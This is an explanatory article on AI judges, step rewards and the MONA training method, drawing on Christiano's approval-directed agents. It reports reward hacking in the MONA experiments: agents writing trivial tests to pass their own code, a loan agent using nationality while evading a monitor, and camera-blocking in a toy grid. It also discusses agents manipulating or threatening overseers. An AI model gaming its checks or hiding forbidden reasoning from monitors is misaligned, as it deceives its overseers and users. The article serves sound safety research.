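# AI judges and rubric rewards for the intermediate steps of AI agents

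## How agents are trained by reward, and why single steps are graded

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking an action, such as running a search, editing a file or calling another program, then reading the result and acting again. Developers use agents to write software and do research, and they build much of the agents' skill through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks repeatedly and receives a numerical score, called a reward, for each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can come from an ordinary program, such as a set of software tests, or from an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's work, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. The reward can be for the finished work or for a single action along the way.

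### One agent, four steps

A small software task for an agent might be to fix a spreadsheet import tool that crashes whenever a date is blank. The agent reads the issue (a written bug report) that a user filed. It searches the code for the function that handles dates and finds the right file. It edits the function so that a blank date no longer causes a crash. Then it runs the project's tests, which pass, and submits the change.

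The *policy* is the model under training, seen as a rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed so far. The rule involves chance, so the same policy can approach the same task differently on a second try. Each action, up to the environment's response, is a *step*, or turn. The environment here is the computer on which the agent works. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on agents that exploit their rewards, defines a step as ending when a reward or response arrives that the policy could take into account. A step is therefore much bigger than a token, which is one of the word fragments that a language model produces in sequence. The edit to the date function is one step and may run to thousands of tokens. The whole sequence of steps, from opening the issue to the last test result, is a *trajectory*.

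### Rewarding the result or the work

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, uses one for its coding agent. When the agent has finished, the environment uploads tests, runs them on the state the agent left, and returns 1.0 if all of them pass and 0.0 otherwise. No judge is involved, and individual steps receive no separate reward.

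An outcome reward can give partial credit. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed, which gives some credit even to an attempt whose whole approach is wrong. An outcome reward can also include an AI judge. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists a judge's check of the submitted code change alongside the test results, but the reward still covers the whole trajectory.

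A *process reward* is a reward for how the agent did the work. The agent may receive it once for the whole trajectory, for example for tidy and efficient work, or separately for each step, for example for finding the right file.

In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, Wolfe credits fixed correctness checks with making long training runs stable, because a deterministic rule is harder to exploit than a learned model of quality. Relying on a fixed rule also limits these checks to tasks with an answer that a program can verify. They don't assess the steps leading to the answer, which is a serious gap on long tasks.

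### The credit-assignment problem

A programmer can easily see where the agent went wrong if the import tool still crashes after four steps, but real trajectories are longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts a typical run on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, at 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. A grade-school mathematics problem takes a model one turn and a few hundred tokens. After a hundred steps, a pass or fail gives very little information about which steps helped. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each step contributed, and so how strongly to reinforce it.

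One remedy is to check each step as it happens. This works fairly well in mathematics, where a line of algebra is usually right or wrong on its own. An agent's steps are harder to judge, because whether a search was a good idea depends on what it returns, which nobody knows beforehand. Zhang adds that a step graded after the fact may look bad even though it was the best one available given what the agent knew at the time. For example, opening a file can be a sensible way to check whether it is the right one, even if it turns out not to be.

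### GRPO with four attempts

Much current agent training leaves the problem unsolved and relies on a large number of attempts. The usual method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems. An older and still common method, PPO, trains a second model alongside the policy to predict how much reward is still to come from any point. That model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. GRPO removes the second model. It has the policy attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

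Say the agent makes four attempts at the blank-date bug. The first and the fourth pass the tests and the other two fail, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The group mean is 0.5. Every reward lies exactly 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 too. GRPO then computes an *advantage* for each attempt, a measure of how much better than the baseline it did:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

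The first attempt's advantage is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and the second's is (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The four advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. The training program makes the actions in the two passing attempts more likely and those in the two failing attempts less likely.

Some teams change the calculation slightly. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Xiaomi, uses 16 attempts per task and skips the division by the standard deviation. Skipping that division here would give +0.5 and −0.5.

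The advantage still applies to the attempt as a whole. Every token in the second attempt gets −1, including those for reading the issue and finding the right file, though both were good steps. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that this follows directly from a reward that arrives only at the end. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a multi-turn version of GRPO that also gives every generated token in a trajectory the same advantage.

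This still produces useful results because the errors average out. If finding the right file makes success more likely, it will turn up more often in attempts that pass than in attempts that fail, and over thousands of attempts the deserved rewards will outweigh the undeserved penalties. But the signal is noisy, and the noise gets worse as trajectories lengthen, though how much worse is unclear. Zhang says at one point that the signal per action is roughly a hundred times weaker relative to the noise at 100 turns than at one, but later in the same survey warns that no multiplier based on length alone holds in general.

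A second weakness is that a task contributes nothing to training when all four attempts fail or all four pass, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one pass and one fail is 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Pu and colleagues work this out for a hard task that the agent solves one time in twenty. Eight attempts give a usable group only 34% of the time, which rises to 81% with thirty-two attempts.

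Grading single steps could address both problems, since it separates good steps from bad ones and gives attempts different scores even when all of them fail. Pu and colleagues argue that making more attempts is better, because step grades are an imperfect proxy for success and training on them pulls the policy towards the proxy. They trained a fairly small open model, with 14 billion parameters, on outcome rewards alone. It gained more than 50 points on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital chores done by writing code, and reached the top of the public leaderboard in February 2026. A long task therefore does not by itself require step grades. But the result depends on having reliable tests and enough computing power to repeat each task many times, and plenty of research work has no tests.

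### How return-to-go gives steps different credit

When steps have their own rewards, the training program needs a rule for combining them. The standard rule is to credit each step with its *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the trajectory. Crediting every step with the trajectory's total reward would be wasteful, because a step cannot have caused what happened before it. OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation*, a 2018 tutorial on reinforcement learning, makes this point under the heading "Don't Let the Past Distract You".

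Using the return-to-go makes no difference with a pure outcome reward. Every reward before the last is zero, so the return-to-go equals the final reward at every step, which is why GRPO gives every step the same credit. With step rewards, the return-to-go can differ from step to step. In the process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a reward model scores each step, the training program normalizes each score against all the step scores in the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards.

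Suppose that in the second attempt at the blank-date bug, the agent found the right file, but its edit suppressed every date error, including those from garbled dates. The tests the agent could run passed, but a hidden test on garbled dates failed. Suppose also that a judge grades the four steps, and that the grades after normalization are +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 and +0.5. These numbers are invented, but the sums work the same way with real ones.

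| Step in the failed attempt | Advantage from the outcome alone | The step's own grade | Return-to-go of the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | −1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Find the file | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Edit the function | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Run the tests | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The edit correctly has the lowest return-to-go. But finding the file, which earned a good grade, has a return-to-go of −0.5 because the figure includes the grade for the bad edit that came afterwards. Training will therefore make finding the file *less* likely.

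If opening a certain file tends to lead agents into bad edits, that step deserves some of the blame. In a single trajectory, though, a bad edit after opening the file may just be bad luck. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdaStep* that step-level credit has this problem in general, because the return observed after a step also depends on later actions and on the environment. Their method relies less on the step-level estimate where later randomness accounts for most of the variation.

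Other designs limit how much a later reward counts toward an earlier step. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a discount factor, so a reward counts for less the more turns separate it from the step. *MTDrive* (2026), a paper on automated driving, assigns each turn's reward only to that turn's tokens. In the example, this rule would produce the "own grade" column, where finding the file keeps its +0.5. The judge gives the same grades in both columns, but training encourages the step in one and discourages it in the other.

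### Reward hacking

The number of earlier steps that get credit for a reward also affects what kind of cheating an agent can learn. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. It happens because almost every reward measures something slightly different from what the designer wants. Farquhar and colleagues classify reward hacking by the number of steps it needs.

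*Single-step* reward hacking takes one action. For example, a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief, and the pleased user rates the answer highly.

*Multi-step* reward hacking requires at least two steps, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Suppose an agent must first write the tests for a program and then write the program. It writes tests that are all correct but all expect the same output, then writes a program that always prints that output. The weak tests alone would only have been lazy work, and the program would have failed any decent set of tests, but together they earn full marks. The weak tests lead to reward only at the next step. Return-to-go counts that later reward toward the earlier step, so training reinforces the writing of weak tests.

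So it matters what a grade on a step means. When a judge gives +0.5 for finding the file, the number could be an estimate of how much that step raised the chance of passing the tests. Zhang reads process reward models this way, as a method of splitting the final reward among the steps that led to it. The same +0.5 could also mean that the judge thought finding the file was a good thing to do at that point, whatever came of it. This second reading is close to a 2014 proposal for an approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest on reflection.

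## The approval-directed agent: the 2014 proposal and its promises

*Approval directed agents*, a 2014 post by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, imagines an AI agent, Arthur, and his human *overseer*, Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. The usual alternative is a *goal-directed* agent, which chooses whatever action it expects to bring about a certain outcome.

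On the blank-date bug, a goal-directed agent would look for the edit that makes the tests pass, while Arthur would look for the edit that Hugh would think best after studying the code for a few hours. Hugh doesn't have to spend those hours, because Arthur predicts what he would say if he did.

About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano put the rule in symbols. Arthur picks the action *a* with the highest V(*a*), which is how good the overseer would, on reflection, consider *a* to be. A goal-directed agent also maximizes a function, but its utility function U scores how the world turns out, while V rests on a person's judgment of an action.

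Hugh should still rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. But Arthur goes by what Hugh would expect, and will pass over an action with better consequences if Hugh wouldn't expect it to have them.

Christiano later placed approval-directed agents in a wider class of *act-based* agents, which also includes agents that do what the user would tell them to do and agents that learn what the user would prefer them to do next. All of them act on the user's short-term preferences, which concern the next action rather than the distant future. Forming a short-term preference can still take a lot of thought, just as a chess player may spend an hour on a single move.

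### The weaker of the two sets the limit

Chess also shows a drawback of the proposal. A goal-directed chess program tries to play moves that are actually good, while Arthur plays moves that Hugh thinks are good. If a sacrifice wins thirty moves later for reasons Hugh would never find, Arthur won't play it. Arthur also won't play a strong move that it fails to spot. Its decisions can therefore be no better than the weaker player of the two could make.

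Christiano argues that Hugh would want such an assistant because the Hugh who rates its actions is hypothetical. The real Hugh can relax while overseeing many agents at once. The hypothetical Hugh can think for longer than would ever be practical, with powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate much smaller decisions, such as each choice about which lines of play to explore in a chess game, rather than the final move. A program that makes billions of such choices, each with careful thought behind it, could play far better than Hugh.

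Much of this depends on the ratings staying hypothetical. If Arthur learns from actual ratings, someone has to do the thinking behind them. *Abstract approval-direction* accepts that this reflection would then be limited to something like a week of work by people and existing AI systems, and leaves open whether that is enough to judge the agent's decisions well.

### Rating with hindsight

Although hindsight helps Hugh rate actions, it can mislead Arthur. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off has 0.01, so Arthur drives across.

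Hugh can fix this by rating actions on what was sensible beforehand, marking down a risky crossing even if the bridge holds. He can also make his ratings reflect how bad each outcome is. Suppose an unnecessary detour scores 0.995 and driving onto a collapsing bridge scores 0. Driving across still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the detour now rates higher. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both.

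Grades given after the outcome is known can therefore be too high for a reckless step that happened to work and too low for a sensible one that didn't.

### The promised benefits

In return for the limit on ability, Christiano expected approval-directed agents to be safer than goal-directed ones in several ways. He supported these expectations with arguments, not experiments.

Christiano expected mistakes in the setup to do limited damage, which he called failing gracefully. If Hugh, the overseer, doesn't care and evaluates actions superficially, Arthur, the agent, becomes a lazy worker, and Hugh soon notices. By contrast, a goal-directed agent with a faulty goal has a reason to hide the fault, because a correction would get in the way of the goal. Christiano allowed one exception, that Hugh might not notice a mistake if he had deliberately approved of actions that concealed it. The exception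 is probably wider, because an overseer who only skims the work may give high ratings to work that merely looks finished, and so reward concealment without meaning to.

The design should also lock in very few choices. Developers of a goal-directed agent may have to settle in advance its goal, its rule for making decisions under uncertainty, its starting beliefs and even its attitude to infinite stakes. The agent might never correct an error in any of these by itself. Arthur can leave such questions open until they arise, then do what Hugh would approve of.

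For the same reason, the overseer should be able to correct the agent's design. Arthur will change its reasoning, its decision procedure or even its overseer if Hugh approves of the change, and will look for its own flaws if he wants it to. *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that has been told to turn itself off but believes it could serve its users better by staying on. The agent shuts down if the user would rate shutting down more highly than staying on.

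Finally, developers should be able to strengthen the overseer and the agent together. To judge an action well enough to guide the agent, the overseer needs to know only what the agent knows, whereas judging outcomes could require evaluating the entire future of the universe. If an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, the overseer only needs to know which box is more likely to hold it given the AI's evidence. Christiano's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* builds on this by proposing that a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter agent, which can oversee a smarter one still, until technology, rather than the overseer, limits how smart the agent can be. This works only if each overseer approves of the move to a stronger one and can recognize a real improvement.

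### Reported approval and internal approval

Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and prediction involves decisions of its own, such as which calculation to run. If Arthur runs a calculation because it will help predict the rating, then Arthur has an internal goal despite looking approval-directed from outside. Christiano's answer was to apply the same rule to these internal decisions, so Arthur should run the calculation because Hugh would rate *running it* highly.

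This matters when Hugh would give a high rating to a harmful action because he doesn't understand it. An agent that maximizes reported approval has an incentive to find that action. An internally approval-directed agent carries out each step of its search in a way Hugh would approve of, and he wouldn't approve of a search for ways to fool him.

When working on the blank-date bug, the first agent might work out what edit would keep Hugh from noticing that garbled dates now pass silently. The second agent would drop that line of thought as soon as it began. It could still make a bad edit by accident, but it wouldn't search for one that Hugh would overrate.

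Approval can't govern every operation inside a computer. A program moves data between two registers because the next instruction requires it, and checking whether Hugh would approve would itself require moving data between registers. The lowest level has to use fixed instructions and simple heuristics. Christiano points out that the same is true of goal-directed agents.

Whether anyone can train an agent whose internal decisions are also approval-directed is a harder question, and Christiano thought it was probably the most important one to follow up. *Abstract approval-direction* describes two ways to organize these decisions. Each decision could aim for a high rating V(*a*) of the final action, or each internal decision *i* could have its own approval function Vᵢ. Christiano preferred the second where possible, but warned that crude versions of it may turn into the first.

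Ordinary training pushes towards the first, because it adjusts a model's weights by working backwards from the output the developer wants. In 2014 Christiano doubted that selecting agents purely by their behaviour could produce approval-directed ones, but he later came to think it probably could. Even so, a good rating for a visible action is weak evidence about how the agent chose it.

### Searching for the overseer's mistakes

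The main objection to the proposal is that if Arthur always takes the action with the highest rating, it will tend to choose actions whose ratings are too high. If Hugh would judge nearly all of a thousand possible edits about right but badly overrate one, that edit may well get the highest rating. More options and a more thorough search make this worse.

Internal approval is meant to prevent it, but how it would do so is vague. *Possibility of act-based agents*, a wiki page by the user IssaRice, lists doubts about this. One is that if the agent doesn't simply pick the option with the top score, somebody has to specify what mathematics it uses instead, or the same problems may return.

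The proposal has a better answer to one kind of exploitation, in which the agent changes the overseer. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, draws on a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski and restates the proposal around this answer, which is to have the *current* human judge the plan. If the agent considers brainwashing Hugh, the overseer, he would rate that plan highly once brainwashed, but he rates it badly now, so the agent doesn't carry it out.

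Suppose action X would manipulate Hugh into rating everything 0.2 higher. Before the manipulation he would give X 0.5 and an honest action Y 0.6, and afterwards he would give them 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that maximizes the rating it will receive compares 0.7 for X with 0.6 for Y, so it manipulates him. Arthur compares the ratings that the same Hugh would give both actions, and Y is 0.1 higher whether those ratings come from before or after the manipulation.

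This doesn't help if reading the proposal misleads Hugh. *Abstract approval-direction* concedes that an agent trained on human ratings could find actions that distort a person's judgment merely by being seen, and that some researchers consider this reason enough to reject the approach.

One defence is to keep actions small. A choice between two files leaves little room for a trick and can't contain a complete plan to take over the rating system. But this defence is weak for a coding agent, since a single edit can run to thousands of tokens. Another defence is to have AI assistants help the overseer look for faults, which only works if the assistants are good at finding them.

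Christiano also replies that goal-directed agents have an exactly analogous problem, because developers can get the goal wrong too, whether they write it down or train it in. Critics answer that an agent has a reason to seek out errors of judgment if it cares about ratings, but a reason to avoid them if it cares about the result itself. That seems right, but it assumes that developers can give an agent the right concern for the result.

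Byrnes is sceptical of the algorithms that Christiano later proposed for building such agents, but thinks the basic idea may be worth saving. He describes two problems that he has not solved. First, no human can inspect the billions or trillions of plans an advanced AI would consider, so the agent needs a learned model of the overseer, and that model's judgments may differ from the real overseer's. Second, even an accurate model would be limited to the overseer's knowledge, so it couldn't evaluate an idea in physics that no human understands.

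### A version for reinforcement learning

Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the proposal into a procedure that somebody could program. It assumes a powerful algorithm for *episodic* reinforcement learning, which divides the agent's experience into separate episodes. Christiano explains in *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL* that the learner maximizes its performance in each episode independently, ignoring interactions between episodes. In the concrete version, each proposed action is a separate episode.

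The procedure uses two learners, A and B:

1. A proposes an action. About 99% of the time, the system simply takes it.
2. In the remaining 1% or so, B can challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, B receives 0 and the system takes the action.
3. If B challenges, a human operator reviews the proposal with help from further approval-directed agents. B gets to consider a challenge to every action these helpers propose.
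4. The operator gives A +1 or −1 for the quality of the proposal, and B +1 or −1 for whether the challenge was appropriate.
5. The system doesn't carry out the challenged action. It asks A for a new one.

The operator therefore scores a proposal that never takes effect, without any result to judge it by. The score covers only that proposal, whereas a return-to-go would also include later grades. The MONA method likewise excludes later rewards from a step's score.

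Christiano thought an implementation needed three properties to succeed. *Explicability* means that the AI is nearly as good at explaining its actions as at choosing them. This is hard for, say, a drone controller, which may fly well without being able to explain a particular motor command. *Efficacy* means that the operator, with AI help, can evaluate proposals as if she were as smart as her helpers. *Soundness* means that the AI can't learn to make proposals that are ineffective but immune to criticism, or that undermine the evaluation itself.

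Christiano was least sure about soundness. B might rebut a lie, but A could win approval by threatening the operator or attacking her computer before B can respond. In an earlier version, a less intelligent program filtered what A and B sent to the operator. Christiano removed it after realizing that A and B might communicate implicitly with the filter, and wrote that this "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come."

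He also noted an easy case, where direct feedback on the task is available. The operator can then let the AI do the task and score the result, and explanations hardly matter. Coding tasks with reliable tests are often like this. But because the score depends on the result, the method starts to look like an outcome reward.

### Conditions for an approval-directed method

Christiano's posts imply a checklist for judging other people's training methods, though he didn't write one. The first condition follows the later procedure and is stricter than the 2014 text, which let Hugh use hindsight.

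1. The overseer rates each action as a thing to do at that point, based on where they expect it to lead. What it actually leads to doesn't determine the rating.
2. Training reinforces an action only for its own rating, with no credit for later ratings or rewards.
3. The rating reflects considered judgment. The overseer has enough time, information and help to understand what the agent knows about the action.
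4. The agent gains nothing by changing the overseer, because the overseer's judgment before the action is the one that counts.
5. For *internal* approval-direction, the overseer's approval also governs how the agent searches for and chooses its actions. High ratings for the visible actions don't establish this.

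## Myopic optimization with approval: the MONA method and its experiments

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, turns the first two of these conditions into a training method. Each step gets credit only for its own reward (*myopic optimization*), which includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task (*non-myopic approval*). Farquhar and colleagues released the method in January 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year. They name Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar goal, and aim to state the idea precisely and test it.

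In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways in which training can make an agent act with the future in mind. In foresight via optimization, training credits each step with its return-to-go, which teaches the agent whatever early moves lead to high rewards later, whether or not anyone understands why. In foresight via reward, the overseer thinks ahead and gives a higher grade to a step that looks useful for what comes next. MONA removes foresight via optimization and relies entirely on foresight via reward.

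Foresight via optimization can find strategies no human understands, which is a problem when the reward is imperfect. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and only later recognized as brilliant. The rules of Go determine the winner unambiguously, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. Most rewards don't measure success that reliably. If an agent gets a high score from an imperfect reward with a strategy its overseer doesn't understand, the overseer may be unable to tell whether the strategy is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the reward. MONA gives up brilliant strategies of this kind in order to avoid the ones that exploit flaws.

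### The two objectives

At each step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a*ᵢ that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ]

while MONA favours the action that maximizes

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the situation at step *i*, and r is the reward for taking an action in it. E is the average over the ways the trajectory might continue, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The first expression is the expected return-to-go. In the second, rᴵ is the *immediate reward* for the step by itself, and rᴬ is the *approval reward*, the overseer's estimate of how much the step improved the prospects for the rest of the task.

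In the blank-date bug example, finding the right file earns no immediate reward because it doesn't fix anything. An overseer who can see that the fix belongs in that file would still give this step a high approval reward. Setting γ to 0 without adding approval would leave the agent with no reason to look for the file.

Take again the agent that writes its own tests before it writes the program, and suppose that an AI judge grades the tests for correctness but not for how much they cover. As in the MONA experiment described below, the grade for the tests counts for a tenth as much as the grade for the program. Thorough tests and easy tests both get full marks from the judge, but the agent's program passes only 60% of the thorough ones and all of the easy ones. (The pass rates are invented, and there is no discounting.)

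| Tests the agent writes | Weighted grade for the tests | Later reward for the program | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests by 0.4, while MONA favours neither the easy tests nor the thorough ones. MONA avoids encouraging the easy tests as long as the judge grades them no higher than the thorough ones, even if it doesn't identify them as a cheat.

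MONA requires few changes to an ordinary training program. After the agent finishes its trajectories, the program splits each one into single-step episodes, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and runs the usual update. The overseer can instead give a single number that covers both kinds of reward, as the judges in the language-model experiments did.

The approval can come from many sources, including human scores, hand-written formulas and AI judges. The agent may explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer grades it, but this also lets the agent try to persuade the overseer to give a higher grade. If training happens offline, the overseer can spend weeks researching a single action. The approval must not depend on what actually happened after the action, which excludes several methods that generate step grades automatically by working backwards from results.

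### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about incentives using *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from each decision to the things it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action. Each action affects the next situation, which affects the one after it, and so on. Under ordinary training, all the later rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward in the trajectory. Under MONA, only the current immediate reward and the current approval count, so the agent has no incentive to control any later situation or reward.

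The theorem still leaves the agent one troublesome incentive, to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. The theorem also describes what training rewards, and a trained model may do things that its training didn't reward. A route to a multi-step hack might happen to look good at every step. The blog post also discusses a worry, which it credits largely to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that a model could reason about its long-term goals while choosing an action and pick one that commits its later selves to those goals. MONA doesn't reward this, but can't rule it out.

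If the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect, MONA finds an optimal policy. If the approval equals the future reward that an expert would collect by taking over after the current step, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it chooses the best next step assuming the expert will do the rest. A MONA agent can therefore outperform the expert, unlike an agent that only imitates the expert.

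"Optimal" here means optimal according to the reward as written. If that reward is flawed, an overseer who could predict it perfectly would approve the first step of a hack, because the hack does earn a high reward. MONA therefore protects against the hack only if the overseer can't foresee it or would object to it.

### Test-driven development

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, fast Google model from 2024, on simple Python exercises. For each exercise, the agent wrote ten tests in its first step and a program in its second. Its reward was the fraction of those tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. Farquhar and colleagues trained the agent on 649 exercises and kept 500 for evaluation. They measured its true performance with a separate set of reliable tests.

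An untrained copy of the same model judged the agent's tests. For each test, the judge worked out the correct output step by step and compared it with the test's expected output. A test got 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output was correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The grade was the average across tests. The judge's instructions did not include checking whether the tests covered the problem.

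Gemini was already good at exercises of this kind, so the researchers told it to behave like a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution, to leave room for improvement during training. They acknowledge that this probably subtly affected what the agent learned.

Both agents improved at first. After 300 to 400 rounds of training, they had stopped making most of the obvious mistakes, but their tests were beginning to differ. One exercise was to write a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of each word in a string. The ordinarily trained agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences and a string containing only a space.

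By about 500 rounds, the ordinarily trained agent was cheating openly. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a function that sorted the list. The length penalty probably made the cheating worse, since returning the list takes fewer characters than sorting it. Later, the ordinarily trained agent settled on functions that always returned the same value.

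Across ten random seeds for each method, the ordinarily trained agent earned a higher measured reward but did worse on the reliable tests, so a developer who saw only the training reward would have chosen the worse agent.

Both agents received the same grades from the same judge. In the comments under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah stresses that the main comparisons changed only whether earlier steps were credited with later rewards. Step grades alone therefore didn't prevent the hack. Ordinary training combined them with the later reward, and the agent learned to satisfy the judge at the first step while setting up an easy win at the second.

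Somewhat surprisingly, the MONA agent kept writing varied tests, even though easy tests are also easier to get right and the judge rewarded correctness. In a longer run, the agent might have drifted towards easy tests. MONA removed the strong incentive to write them in this experiment, but the judge did not reward thoroughness.

### Loan applications

The second experiment also had two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash. The agent summarized an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A copy of the model with fixed weights monitored the summary and penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality.

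The researchers built the data so that breaking the rule would earn more reward. The applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that relied on cash flow and ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Over five seeds, the ordinarily trained agent scored well above 0.4 and received almost no penalties from the monitor. It was using the forbidden information undetected. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and kept the original correct answer. The ordinarily trained agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the change and also rarely triggered the monitor.

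In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's grade, so that the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but the results hardly changed. The agent still used nationality without mentioning it openly. The researchers think the model already avoided mentioning it before this training began. The monitor's grade therefore had little effect on either agent, and the difference between them came from whether the summary got credit for the decision that followed it.

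Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether the hack needed both steps. They gave the agent's summaries to a frozen Gemini model and compared its decisions with the agent's. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model did nearly as well as the agent, so the agent's performance came mostly from its summaries. Later it did much better than the frozen model, which suggests that the agent had learned to coordinate the two steps.

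### The camera and the boxes

To study trajectories longer than two steps, the researchers used a toy environment called Camera Dropbox, a small grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can hack the reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

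In this experiment, the researchers calculated the overseer's approval. They worked out a policy that solves the task as intended and used the value of each situation under that policy as the overseer's foresight. They could then add random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. They also varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps whose rewards count towards an action. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon covering the whole episode is ordinary reinforcement learning.

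With exact approval and a horizon of 1, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. Noise in the approval made the short-sighted agent worse at the task, and it needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, though, there was a horizon long enough for the agent to do the job and too short for it to find the hack. In a version where the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe.

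Developers wouldn't know in advance how many steps a real hack needs, so they would have to guess low. A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

Another experiment in the toy world started an agent from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it out of the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the intended behaviour. This rules out the explanation that MONA works only because the agent never comes across the hack.

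Another environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but always went back to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. Ordinary training doesn't find every hack that would increase reward, and the successful experiments used tasks built to make hacks easy to find. Those experiments show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would matter for a coding agent that takes a hundred steps and has no obvious way to cheat.

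### When approval depends on results

Limiting each step to its own reward isn't enough if that reward contains information about what happened later. The researchers tested this in the loan task by keeping the short horizon but replacing the AI judge that approved the summary. They gave the summary to a frozen model, let it decide on the loan, and used the score for that decision as the approval.

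The hack reappeared under this test of whether a summary is useful. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality, and changing the nationality again changed the decisions. This happened even though the test sounds reasonable and the agent in training can't coordinate with its future self, since a different model makes the decision.

Under the original scheme, a summary got a high grade if it looked right to the judge. Under the new frozen-model scheme, it got a high grade if it led to a profitable decision, by whatever means. MONA therefore requires both that the grade come from the judge's assessment of the step, not from the step's result, and that later rewards not affect the training of earlier steps. Ordinary training with a judge's step grades meets only the first requirement, because later rewards still affect earlier steps. The frozen-model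 scheme blocks those later rewards but fails the first requirement, because its grade depends on the result.

### Six ways to construct approval

The degree to which a step's score depends on what the agent's actions actually lead to is its *outcome dependence*. Farquhar and colleagues expect that more of it will generally bring higher measured rewards and less safety. They describe six ways of constructing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

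1. **The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves.** They approve of the action if it would help them do so. On the blank-date bug, a programmer would approve of an edit that they could build on. This is among the safest options and the most restrictive, because the agent gets no credit for a plan that the overseer couldn't carry out.
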